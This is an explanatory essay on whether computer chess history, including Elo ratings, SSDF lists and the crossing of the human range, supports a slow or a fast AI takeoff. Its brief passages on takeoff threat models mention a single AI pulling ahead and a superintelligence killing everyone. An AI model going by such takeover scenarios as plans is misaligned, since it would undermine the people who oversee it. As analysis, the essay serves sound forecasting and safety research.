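# The computer chess record as evidence in the AI takeoff debate

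## Why did computer chess enter the argument about how fast AI will advance?

People use computer chess as evidence about how fast AI in general will advance because it offers a decades-long record of machines going from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human player. Few other skills have such a record. Programs that could play a full game date from the 1950s, and hobbyists and researchers measured their strength for much of the time since. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in a six-game match, and chess programs, which players call engines, are now far stronger than any human.

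That argument is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expect takeoff to be steady and last for years, while others expect it to be over in months or less, with little warning. Both expectations build on an idea from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In 1965, Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This loop, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

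Such a loop does not always explode. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, explained why using a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total never exceeds two units. If k is 1.1, each round is bigger than the one before, and growth continues until something outside the loop stops it. Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If k is below one, AI research fizzles out. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If k is well above one, a single AI can get far ahead of everyone else. Much of the takeoff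 debate is a search for evidence about which outcome to expect.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, has proposed a test for telling a gradual takeoff from a sudden one. The takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output currently doubles about every 25 years. People call Christiano's view "slow", although doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, nearly seven times today's rate. In a September 2021 chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year, and then a superintelligent AI to kill everyone within seconds.

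Christiano and Yudkowsky both think that AI will speed up AI research. Christiano described a point at which AI makes the whole field twice as fast, with the next doubling perhaps six months later and another three months after that. He doubts that this feedback loop can reach full strength without a weaker version coming first. Yudkowsky replied that the weaker version might come only days before the strong one, since the reaction in a nuclear pile goes from dying down to growing when k, the neutron multiplication factor, rises from just 0.999 to 1.001.

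The length of a takeoff is separate from its smoothness. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the two camps' assumptions, counts even a short takeoff as continuous if capabilities rise without sudden jumps. Such a jump is called a discontinuity, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has been rising by 50 points a year and one invention lifts it 500 points above that trend, the discontinuity is ten years.

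How people should prepare for advanced AI depends on how fast it will arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, points out that a gradual takeoff leaves time to test AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and to win government support. In a sudden takeoff, the safety work has to be ready in advance, without trial and error, and whoever has the first dangerous system may control the whole process.

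### The search for precedents

Nobody has seen a complete AI takeoff, so people look for past cases that might resemble one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, conducted the most systematic search. Discover reported that the project at one stage offered between $50 and $500 for good examples of sudden technological leaps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the project had examined 37 technological trends by then. The project's summary page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), lists ten events that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Large jumps therefore happen, but the project considers even those equal to ten years of progress rare.

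The debate has too many precedents to choose from. Yudkowsky likes to cite nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft, the step from chimpanzees to humans, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat top players of the board game Go. Christiano prefers the Industrial Revolution, ships, computers and chess engines. Astral Codex Ten uses the old phrase "reference class tennis" for this exchange of analogies and judges that neither man entirely avoids it.

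In 2013, Yudkowsky listed chess among a dozen or so growth histories, some exponential and some not, and concluded that no single rule covers them all. He wanted causal models instead. For chess, that would mean describing strength as a function of computing resources and the total time engineers had spent improving the algorithms. This is a much higher standard than citing a growth curve, and chess meets perhaps half of it, because the hardware is often on record but the engineers' hours mostly aren't. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, remarked that even for a one-person chess project it is unclear how much time that person spent, or how much came from other people's ideas.

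### What chess offers a forecaster

Chess was important to AI research long before anyone argued about takeoff. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* traces the connection to Turing, who published a complete chess program in 1951 and carried out its instructions by hand, and to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon wrote in 1949 that the problem was "of no practical importance" but hoped that work on it would lead to progress on more significant problems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, mentioned chess twenty times in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. Many people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, which is partly why Deep Blue's win received so much attention.

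Computer chess also appeals to forecasters for more practical reasons. The record is long, and the task has stayed the same from the 1960s to the 2020s, whereas researchers in translation and image recognition keep moving to harder tests. Machines and people can also be rated on the same scale. Since 1984 the Swedish Chess Computer Association has kept a rating list, the SSDF list, based on thousands of games between engines on stated hardware. When Christiano wanted a comparable history for Go, he noted that nobody keeps such detailed records for that game.

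Forecasters use chess because its record is good, but that doesn't make it typical of AI progress. Grace warned that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about, particularly when developers use the measure to guide their work.

### The Elo rating

The scale in question is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for human players and which chess officials adopted. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction of how they will score against each other:

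expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or half the points. With a lead of 100 rating points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or about 64 percent. With a lead of 400 rating points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91 percent.

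The formula depends only on the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, so a list based purely on games between engines needs some outside link to human ratings before anyone can say that an engine has passed the world champion. A 100-point gap also predicts the same score between two beginners as between two grandmasters. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a human beginner at around 800 and the highest rating that any human has reached at 2882. With that gap, the formula predicts that the beginner would score roughly one point in 160,000 games. No one could check that by playing, so the scale connects the two only through chains of opponents much closer in strength.

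Each additional 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies the stronger player's expected points, relative to the weaker player's, by ten. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), part of a series on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that one could replace every Elo rating with its exponential and use ratios in place of differences. The predictions would be identical, but "steady progress" in chess, which means a steady number of Elo points per year, would become an exponential curve instead of a straight line. Felten thought Elo the more natural choice, a reasonable view but one based on convention, because chess officials had settled on it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced at 200 Elo points.

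### How a program chooses a move

For most of its history, computer chess has relied on tree search, in which an engine chooses a move by examining the positions that possible moves and replies lead to. The possibilities branch with every move, so the engine cannot follow them all to the end of the game. It stops after some number of steps and scores each position it has reached. The simplest score is the total value of the engine's pieces minus the opponent's, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Real engines also account for factors such as the safety of the king.

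Suppose that material is level and the engine has three moves to consider. It can capture a pawn with its queen, make a quiet rook move, or give check with a knight that attacks an enemy rook at the same time. On the opponent's turns the program takes the lowest score among the replies, because a good opponent will choose that one. On the engine's own turns it takes the highest. The score for each move then depends on how many steps, counting both sides' moves, the program looks ahead:

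| Move | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| Quiet rook move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knight gives check | 0 | 0 | +5 |

When the program searches one step ahead, the pawn capture looks best. At two steps, it finds that another piece protects the pawn, so the capture loses the queen. At three steps, it finds that the opponent must respond to the check, after which the knight takes the rook. The scoring rule stayed the same, and the better choice came entirely from searching further ahead.

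Looking further ahead takes much more computation. A typical position allows thirty or more legal moves, so a full search covers about 30 positions at one step, 900 at two and 27,000 at three. Programmers have found ways to skip most of the useless branches, but each extra step still multiplies the work. Yudkowsky's list of facts includes the result that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program a linear increase in search depth, which in turn seems to give a linear increase in Elo rating.

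### The argument from chess

Several people have cited the chess record for different purposes. Yudkowsky used it in 2013 as one fact among many about how much more computing power and better algorithms improve performance. In her report for MIRI the same year, Grace found that chess programs had gained around fifty Elo points a year over four decades. Her later work at AI Impacts examined how long they took to cross the human range and looked for jumps in the SSDF list. Felten argued on the CITP blog in January 2018 that if designing better machines resembles chess, where exponential growth in inputs produced only linear gains, then Good's intelligence explosion will not happen. In a September 2021 conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published as a transcript, Christiano cited the SSDF list and asked Yudkowsky what he thought a graph of engine quality over time would look like.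 Yudkowsky guessed that it would show a small jump for Deep Blue and another for DeepMind's programs, and added that he had no strong opinion about the chess trend.

None of them asserts the whole of the simple argument for a gradual takeoff that one can draw from chess. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. Chess programs took decades to climb from beginner strength to beyond the world champion.
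2. Their ratings rose at a nearly constant pace during that time, without a large jump.
3. Faster hardware drove much of the rise, and each equal gain in rating required multiplying the computing power again.
4. Other abilities, including the ability to do AI research, depend on computing power and human effort in roughly the way that chess strength does.
5. When AI does the research itself, the extra effort will not outrun the rising cost of each further gain.

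Conclusion: AI in general will move through the human range and beyond it gradually, over years or decades.

We can check the historical claims about how long the climb took, how even it was and what drove it against ratings and hardware, although cases such as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, complicate them. We can't use rating lists to establish whether other abilities are analogous to chess. The premise Yudkowsky most plainly rejects is the one about AI doing its own research. Human engineers, whose brains run at a constant speed, produced the historical curves, so he expects faster or smarter engineers to make faster progress than those curves show. Grace expressed a similar reservation in the introduction to her own data. She wrote that AI systems may be more productive researchers than people and may attract far more investment, so past rates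 of improvement are not necessarily a strong guide to what follows human-level AI. Felten said that he found diminishing returns in machine design "very plausible" but that nobody could know for sure.

Christiano needs only part of the argument, the claim that improvement comes without great leaps in fields where many people are already trying hard. He expects AI progress to accelerate a great deal, so he doesn't need to assume that the pace is constant or that self-improvement changes nothing. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

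Most of the progress in the chess record also took place below the level of the best human players, whereas takeoff begins at roughly human ability. Using the record to predict takeoff therefore requires assuming that progress just after machines match people will be about as fast as progress just before. Christiano openly assumes this, unless research effort is growing much faster by then. Yudkowsky's chain reaction analogy illustrates how the assumption could fail.

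## How long did chess programs take to go from beginner to beyond the world champion?

The usual answers are 40 years and 49 years. Both counts begin in 1957 with the Bernstein program, which ran on an IBM mainframe and was probably the first to play complete games of chess. The 40-year count ends with Deep Blue's win in 1997. AI Impacts prefers the 49-year count, which ends in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF rating list. The highest human rating by then was Kasparov's 2851. Rybka's rating also exceeds Magnus Carlsen's 2014 record of 2882, so using the later record gives the same year.

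The nine-year difference arises partly because Deep Blue was a supercomputer, while Rybka ran on an ordinary PC. It also arises because AI Impacts does not count the 1997 match as the end point, since a player can win a match without having the higher rating. The error margins in Sandin (2023), *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, support this objection, as an engine's rating is still uncertain by about 50 points either way after 200 games. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so a six-game match would leave an uncertainty of nearly 300 points. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post on how well engines play with less computing power, plots Deep Blue at 2900, a value its author chose "a bit arbitrarily".

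AI Impacts rates the Bernstein program at about 800. Chess programs gained 2,102 points over the next 49 years to reach 2902, an average of about 43 points a year. Felten and Grace both gave a figure of about 50. If the climb ended in 1997 with Deep Blue at 2900, the average would be 52.5. Changing the end date alone therefore moves the result from below Felten's figure to above it.

### How the Swedish list works

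The final rating in the 49-year count comes from the SSDF list, which Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* describes as the most established of several such lists. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF*, Johan Enroth founded the association's forerunner in 1979, in connection with a computer chess magazine. SSDF testers run slow games. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) gives the pace as 40 moves in two hours and then 20 an hour, an average of three minutes a move throughout.

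The list for the end of 2023 covers 164,540 games by 440 "computers", each an engine on a particular machine, so the same engine can appear twice. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), Stockfish 9 is rated 3474 on a 3.6 GHz processor and 3437 on an older 2.4 GHz one.

New engines mostly play 40-game matches against a handful of opponents, and the Elo formula converts the results into ratings. The leader at the end of 2023 was Leela Chess Zero 0.29.0, which uses a neural network to judge positions. It had scored 63 percent in 600 games against opponents with an average rating of 3493. That score corresponds to a lead of about 92 points, which would put Leela at 3585, close to the 3586 that Sandin gives. The 95 percent margin extends from 28 points below Sandin's figure to 30 points above it. The next eight engines all have ratings in that range, so the list is a much better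 guide to how far engines have improved in a decade than to which one is best.

### Matching the list to human ratings

Games between engines establish only the gaps between their ratings, so someone has to choose the level of the whole scale. Chess Engines Diary (2025), a hobby list that draws on more than 700,000 games, sets the rating of one engine, Critter 1.6a, at 3230. Every other rating depends on that choice, including Stockfish's rating of about 3760.

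The Swedish association tried to keep its ratings in line with human ratings, but repeatedly found that it had set them too high. Chess Programming Wiki records reductions every year from 1985 to 1989, totaling about 180 points. In 2000 the association subtracted another 100. Together these corrections equal about 280 points, or more than five years of progress at 50 points a year. The wiki shows no further correction before 2006, so the comparison between Rybka and Kasparov depends on an adjustment that was already six years old.

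Between 1984 and 2006 the top of the list rose by about 58 points a year, so a 100-point error in the list's level would move the crossing date by nearly two years. The true crossing would be later if the level was still too high in 2006, and earlier if the association had lowered it too far. Small differences in judgment also affect the date. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the passing of human level in 2005, with the engine Shredder 9, but further on gives about 2006 as the year when PC engines reached Kasparov's level.

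In 2000 the association lowered every rating by 100 points because those at the top were too high compared with human ratings. If the lower ratings were about right, the scale was stretched, and subtracting the same amount from every rating did not correct that. On a stretched scale, an engine's gain of 100 points over other engines represents a smaller gain over people. One plausible explanation for the stretching is that engines that choose moves in similar ways also make similar mistakes. An engine that looks a little further ahead than its rival can exploit those mistakes repeatedly, but it gains less from the same advantage against a human, who makes different mistakes.

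The top of the scale is hard to check directly because the best players don't compete with the best engines. The International Computer Games Association produced a set of posters, *World Computer Chess Championship* (2024), for the fiftieth anniversary of the world championship for engines. The posters list Carlsen, rated 2831, as a "Non-Participant" and put some engines as high as 3600. If the two scales matched, Carlsen could expect about one point in every 85 games against a 3600 engine.

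AI Impacts suggests that the human rating record would be lower if top players had not been able to learn from chess programs, and notes that Carlsen has called AlphaZero his "hero". This makes little difference to the date when engines passed the human record, because Carlsen's record is only 31 points above Kasparov's, and engines were gaining that much in about half a year.

### The time allowed for each move

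An engine's strength depends on how long it can think, so the date when engines passed people depends on the time allowed. *A closer look at chess scalings* measured the effect by playing Stockfish 8 against a copy of itself with half the time. When the engine could examine about 17 million positions per move, halving its time made it only 14 points weaker. When the copy with less time could examine only about 4,300 positions per move, it was 335 points weaker.

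The post also mentions a rule of thumb among engine users that each doubling of thinking time is worth about 70 points. By that rule, an engine given thirty minutes a move instead of three would gain about 230 points, or between four and five years of progress at 50 points a year. If the human opponent got no extra time, the date when engines passed the world champion could therefore be placed several years before 2006.

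If both sides get more time, the date is probably later. People examine far fewer positions than engines do but choose them much better, and extra time seems to have helped them more than it helped the engines of the 1990s. Engines therefore did best against people in fast games. In correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move, people probably stayed ahead until some time after Deep Blue's win. No single date covers all forms of the game, and the 2006 date is for an ordinary PC at about three minutes a move.

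### Ratings since 2006

Engines kept improving after they passed the best humans. AI Impacts gives the highest SSDF rating as 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July 2020. It puts the progress beyond human level at about 11 years in its page summary, but at least 14 years further down. The second figure is right for a period from 2006 to 2020. The 11-year figure would fit an end date of 2017, when AlphaZero's creators put its rating just below 3500, but AI Impacts doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

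Two versions of Leela Chess Zero led the following later lists:

| SSDF list | Leading engine | Rating | Games played |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Leela Chess Zero 0.28.2 | 3591 | 280 |
| December 2022 | Leela Chess Zero 0.28.2 | 3575 | 772 |
| May 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.29.0 | 3610 | 297 |
| December 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.29.0 | 3586 | 600 |

Both versions of Leela started with high ratings that later fell. The first lost 16 points between *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) and the December list. The second passed 3600 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), before any other engine, and lost 24 points by the end of the year. Such drops are expected when the leader has played only a few hundred games, because a new engine is more likely to come top if it has been lucky, and further games reduce the effect of that luck. A graph of the highest rating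 on each list will therefore be slightly too high.

The leader in December 2023 was rated 3586, which was 684 points above Rybka's 2006 rating. By the Elo formula, the 2006 Rybka would score about 2 percent against it. Most of that gain came before July 2020, and the top rating rose by only 28 points in the next three and a half years. People disagree about whether ratings are approaching a ceiling, but unchanged test hardware may have contributed to the slowdown. The SSDF's latest general test machine was the same in December 2020 and December 2023, and one reader replied to Sandin that a newer processor would be about four times as fast.

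More recent ratings use other scales. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the engine Reckless 0.9.0 at 4101 in Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game. In another variant, Chess324, Stockfish 18 leads with 3829. These ratings come from different games played at a faster pace, and the scale has a different starting point, so subtracting Rybka's 2902 from either would not measure progress since 2006. Banks advises readers to compare several lists before judging an engine's strength.

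### Before and after 1984

The record is reliable from 1984 onwards, at least for the differences between engines. That part begins with the Novag Super Constellation, a tabletop chess computer with a 4 MHz processor and a rating of 1631. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) gives a figure for each year from 1985 to 2023, but those up to 2019 were read by hand from a Chess.com video because the data could not be obtained in another format. Anyone who joins lists from before and after 2000 also has to allow for the 100-point reduction, and one apparent jump in 2008 may be peculiar to the Swedish list. None of these problems casts doubt on a rise of nearly 2,000 points.

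There is much less evidence for the years before 1984. AI Impacts looked for low ratings of early programs and found no source that explained its numbers, although people commonly rate the programs of the 1950s and 1960s between 800 and 1200. The 800 for 1957 comes from a graph in *Robot*, a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to say where he got it. It must be a later estimate, because the US Chess Federation did not adopt Elo's system until 1960.

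Another graph, published by L. Stephen Coles in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's* in 2002, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. Coles gives no source either, and his date is hard to believe because it is seven years before the Bernstein program. AI Impacts used Moravec's graph because it considered him more reliable and wanted any error to make the human range look narrower. With Coles's starting point, going from beginner to beyond the world champion would have taken about 56 years.

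AI Impacts also infers from Moravec's graph that programs went from first playing chess to playing like a beginner in almost no time. It warns that none of the sources for this seem very reliable, and concludes only that this stage probably did not last for decades.

If one joins Moravec's starting point to the Swedish list anyway, the pace changes sharply in 1984:

| Period | Rating at start and end | Years | Points a year |
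|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1631 | 27 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 22 | 58 |
| 2006–2023 | 2902 to 3586 | 17 | 40 |

From 1984 to 2023, programs gained an average of 50 rating points a year, in line with Felten. Before 1984 the average was 31, and the rate changes exactly where the data switch from Moravec's graph to the Swedish list. That looks more like an error from combining the two sources than a sudden improvement in chess programming. The Bernstein program ran on a mainframe, while the Super Constellation was a machine sold for home use.

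A program that started at 800 in 1957 and gained 50 points a year would have reached 2150 by 1984, about 500 points more than the Super Constellation. The best mainframe programs of 1984 were quite possibly that strong, in which case the climb was steady from the start. But the Swedish list began with home chess computers, so it can't confirm this. If the Super Constellation represented the best play of its day, a steady 50 points a year would mean that programs reached beginner level only in about 1967 and took 39 years from there to reach Rybka's level.

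## Does chess show that the range of human ability is wide or narrow?

A well-known argument implies that chess programs should have climbed from beginner to champion quickly, because the least and most able humans have almost the same brain. The argument builds on Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), which compares two ways of drawing intelligence as a line. The everyday line runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because people deal socially only with other people. Yudkowsky's preferred line places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the two humans side by side, and extends far to the right.

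Yudkowsky measures distance on this line by differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them may be minor. The village idiot and the chimpanzee are much further apart. He also sees plenty of room above Einstein, because human brains evolved for hunting and social argument and are awkward to use for physics. He places planet-sized computers from science fiction on the far right, while admitting that it is a fallacy to reason from fiction. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with the diagram at a conference in 2006, telling him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

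The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), Bostrom thinks the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. He also wrote that, on a less parochial view, a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*).

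The argument for a sudden jump in AI ability has to assume that building an AI as able as Einstein takes little more work than building one as able as the village idiot, because the positions of minds on a line don't determine how fast AI will move along it. On that assumption, AI could reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day. This timetable comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and once found the argument very convincing.

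Bostrom also used the scale to make a weaker point, that people may not notice an AI improving while it still seems stupid to them. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, objected that this only explains how people might mistake easy progress for hard progress and gives no reason to think progress will be easy.

### Chess as a counterexample

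Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, used chess to challenge the claim that AI would cross the range of human ability quickly. A graph by Coles, reproduced in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, shows programs taking roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800. Coles apparently wrote his article before 1993, so the last part of the graph is a projection. The Swedish rating list covers the years Coles projected, and it supports Grace on the timing.

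Grace then extended the argument from single skills to general ability. If AI improves gradually at each of many skills, and passes through the human range at a different time for each, its overall ability shouldn't improve much faster than the individual skills do. She therefore expected general AI to take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher.

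The similarity of human brains still needs explaining. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. The slow cars have broken fuel tanks but already contain nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, so an afternoon of repairs may be enough to make one fast. A car built from scratch may still be two centuries of engineering away from high speed when it matches the slowest car in the yard. Less able people could likewise have damaged versions of a very good design, which an AI at their level would not have.

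Harmful mutations could maintain a spread of human ability however hard it was to improve the design, because each generation introduces new ones while natural selection removes some of the old. One reader replied that computers might also quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace answered that the best AI at any time is by definition the best anyone has built, so it would be strange if many easy repairs remained.

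This reply weakens the narrow-range argument without establishing a slow takeoff. If mutations would produce a spread of ability anyway, a wide spread isn't evidence that AI will be slow to cross it. AI Impacts accepts this and says one can conclude little about the pace of AI from human variation alone. The case against a quick crossing therefore depends on how AI has progressed, and chess is the best-documented example.

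### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

Alexander had used the narrow-range argument himself in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). To illustrate a slow takeoff, he invented a scale with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200. At a steady pace, AI would take nearly three times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein as from a rat to the village idiot. Under the narrow-range argument, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is almost nothing.

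In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander wrote that Grace's evidence from chess and other fields pointed the opposite way, toward a wide human range, and that he found it convincing overall. He still wanted to know how the range could be so wide. He thought mutations might explain why people differ, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein should look large compared with the gap between an average person and a mouse.

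Alexander considered the possibility that human brains are badly suited to chess. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it manages a couple of operations per second. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, with strong players able to use more of the brain's underlying power. Weak players would then be close to the worst possible players, even though their brains are extremely powerful. Alexander objected that driving uses abilities the brain does have built in, yet self-driving cars at the time seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers. This is a reason to doubt that the explanation applies generally, but it could still be right about chess. If so, the wide range of human chess ability may be weak evidence about abilities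 that come naturally to people.

Alexander also considered that a program may be far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others. Long after Deep Blue's win, people could still exploit engines' weaknesses, and a human and an engine working as a team could beat either one alone. If programs had crossed the human range in tactical calculation within a year or two in the 1980s, and in long-term planning just as quickly twenty years later, their overall ratings could still have risen slowly through the human range. Alexander accepted that this happens but was surprised that the average would land within the human range so often.

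Alexander thought the data best fitted the explanation that people really are far beyond other animals, which leaves a lot of room for people to differ. On another invented scale, he put a mouse at 10, a chimpanzee at 20, the village idiot at 50, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. He looked for support in the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger as a difference (5 units against 2), and he didn't know which comparison to use.

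He also compared brain volumes, which are a crude proxy for intelligence. They ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters in a sample of 46 men, while chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. He described the gap between the largest and smallest human brains as about equal to the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. The first gap is 450 cubic centimeters and the second is at least 550, so calling them about equal was generous, although he allowed for chimpanzees' smaller bodies.

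If this explanation is right, AI that improves steadily would take a long time to get through the human range in areas such as scientific planning, just as it did in chess. Alexander also found the explanation worrying, because it would mean that evolution produced an enormous increase in intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He acknowledged that existing AI progress, including in chess engines, didn't look like that.

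### Trained skill and general ability

The width of the human range in chess depends heavily on which humans one compares. AI Impacts quotes 1500 for an average player and 2200 for professional level. The table measures the distance from each level to Carlsen's record of 2882, and converts it into years at 50 points a year:

| Starting level | Points below 2882 | Years at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|
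| Beginner, 800 | 2,082 | 42 |
| Average player, 1500 | 1,382 | 28 |
| Professional, 2200 | 682 | 14 |

Even the average player in this table is someone who plays chess. Most people don't, so none of these levels corresponds to Yudkowsky's village idiot or to a typical adult.

The 2,082 points also include the effects of practice. Matthew Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), argued that Grace's evidence doesn't separate competence, which is how well someone performs now, from the ability to learn. Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett has hardly played at all, so Carlsen's advantage over him doesn't show that Carlsen is vastly more intelligent. Barnett expects people with the same background and motivation to learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. He attributes many of the remaining differences to "broken parts", like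 Grace's broken fuel tank.

A reader of Grace's post made a similar point with an analogy from machine learning. If developers train a language model on general text and then give it extra training on British history, its history scores may rise a great deal, perhaps as much as they would from twenty years of progress in general models, while its general ability barely changes. The reader wanted to see how long AI takes to cross the human range when everyone has had the same amount of special training. He also suspected that people choose competitive games like chess partly because practice makes such a difference in them, which would make the human range in chess unusually wide.

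If Carlsen was near beginner level at five, he gained the full 2,082 points through about 18 years of practice, with no change in his brain's basic design. A gap of that size therefore can't show that two people's brains differ much. But the similarity of two brains doesn't mean that engineers will close such a gap quickly, since programs took 49 years to cover it.

### How much of the chess scale do humans occupy?

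The narrow-range argument is about the share of the whole ability scale that people take up, which we can estimate for chess. A natural bottom for the scale is a player who picks legal moves at random. That player's rating is uncertain, so the table below uses both 0 and 400. The top should be perfect play, but nobody knows its rating. The table uses the rating of the best engine at the end of 2023, which is certainly too low, and assumed ratings of 4000 and 5000. In each case, the human range is the 2,082 points from 800 to 2882.

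| Top of the scale | Human share if random play is 0 | Human share if random play is 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 3586 (best engine, end of 2023) | 58% | 65% |
| 4000 | 52% | 58% |
| 5000 | 42% | 45% |

On any of these assumptions, human ability covers a large part of the scale. If random play is rated 0, perfect play would have to be rated about 20,800, more than 17,000 points above the best engine, for the human range to shrink to a tenth of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4000, even the range from the average player to the champion would cover 35 percent, and the range from professional to champion would cover 17 percent.

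The share of the rating scale that humans span is more informative than the number of points, because the number depends on the rules of the game. If officials counted a best-of-three match, with draws replayed, as a single game, a player with a 100-point lead, who now wins 64 percent of decisive games, would win about 70 percent of these matches, and the lead would become about 150 points. The distance from beginner to champion would grow to roughly 3,100 points without anybody playing better. The rest of the scale would stretch by about the same factor, so the human share would hardly change.

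The share of the scale that humans cover does change on Felten's exponential version, where every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's rating by ten. With random play at 0 Elo and perfect play at 4000, the share drops from 52 percent to 0.16 percent, although both scales fit the same games. Alexander had the same difficulty with brain sizes, where the answer depended on whether he divided or subtracted.

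Neither version of the chess scale can rate a mouse. Even the random mover makes only legal moves, and although the rules of chess are easy to program, Yudkowsky's line puts the large differences between minds well below the point at which an animal could learn them. A chess rating therefore leaves out most of the distance to which Yudkowsky compares the human range.

AI Impacts suggests also measuring intelligence by how hard it is to build a machine that has it. This suits the takeoff question better, since it doesn't depend on how one labels a scale of intelligence. If we measure difficulty in years of work, the human range accounts for 49 of the 66 years from 1957 to 2023, or about three-quarters. That share will keep falling as long as engines keep improving. This measure also treats every year as equally productive, which would be misleading if the resources available each year changed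 a lot.

### A wide range or slow inputs

If chess programs took a long time to cross the human range, the range may be wide, or the things that drive progress may have arrived slowly. Grace raised this possibility herself when she compared chess programs with brains. Programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled in speed. She estimated, very roughly, that people would gain about 300 points if their brains doubled in size.

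Grace's estimate starts from the correlation between brain size and intelligence, which is about one-third. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10 percent, so doubling brain size is an increase of around seven standard deviations, and a third of that is a little over two standard deviations of intelligence. If about half of that carries over to chess, the gain is one standard deviation of chess skill, or around 300 points. Grace called each of these correlations "problematic". Also, a correlation among people whose brains differ by a few hundred cubic centimeters may not hold for a brain twice the normal size.

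Still, her figures show how much the crossing time can change while the range stays the same. At 60 points per doubling, hardware has to double about 35 times to cover 2,082 points. At 300 points, seven doublings are enough. Leaving better programs aside:

| Time for hardware to double | Crossing at 60 points per doubling | Crossing at 300 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 69 years | 14 years |
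| Six months | 17 years | 3.5 years |

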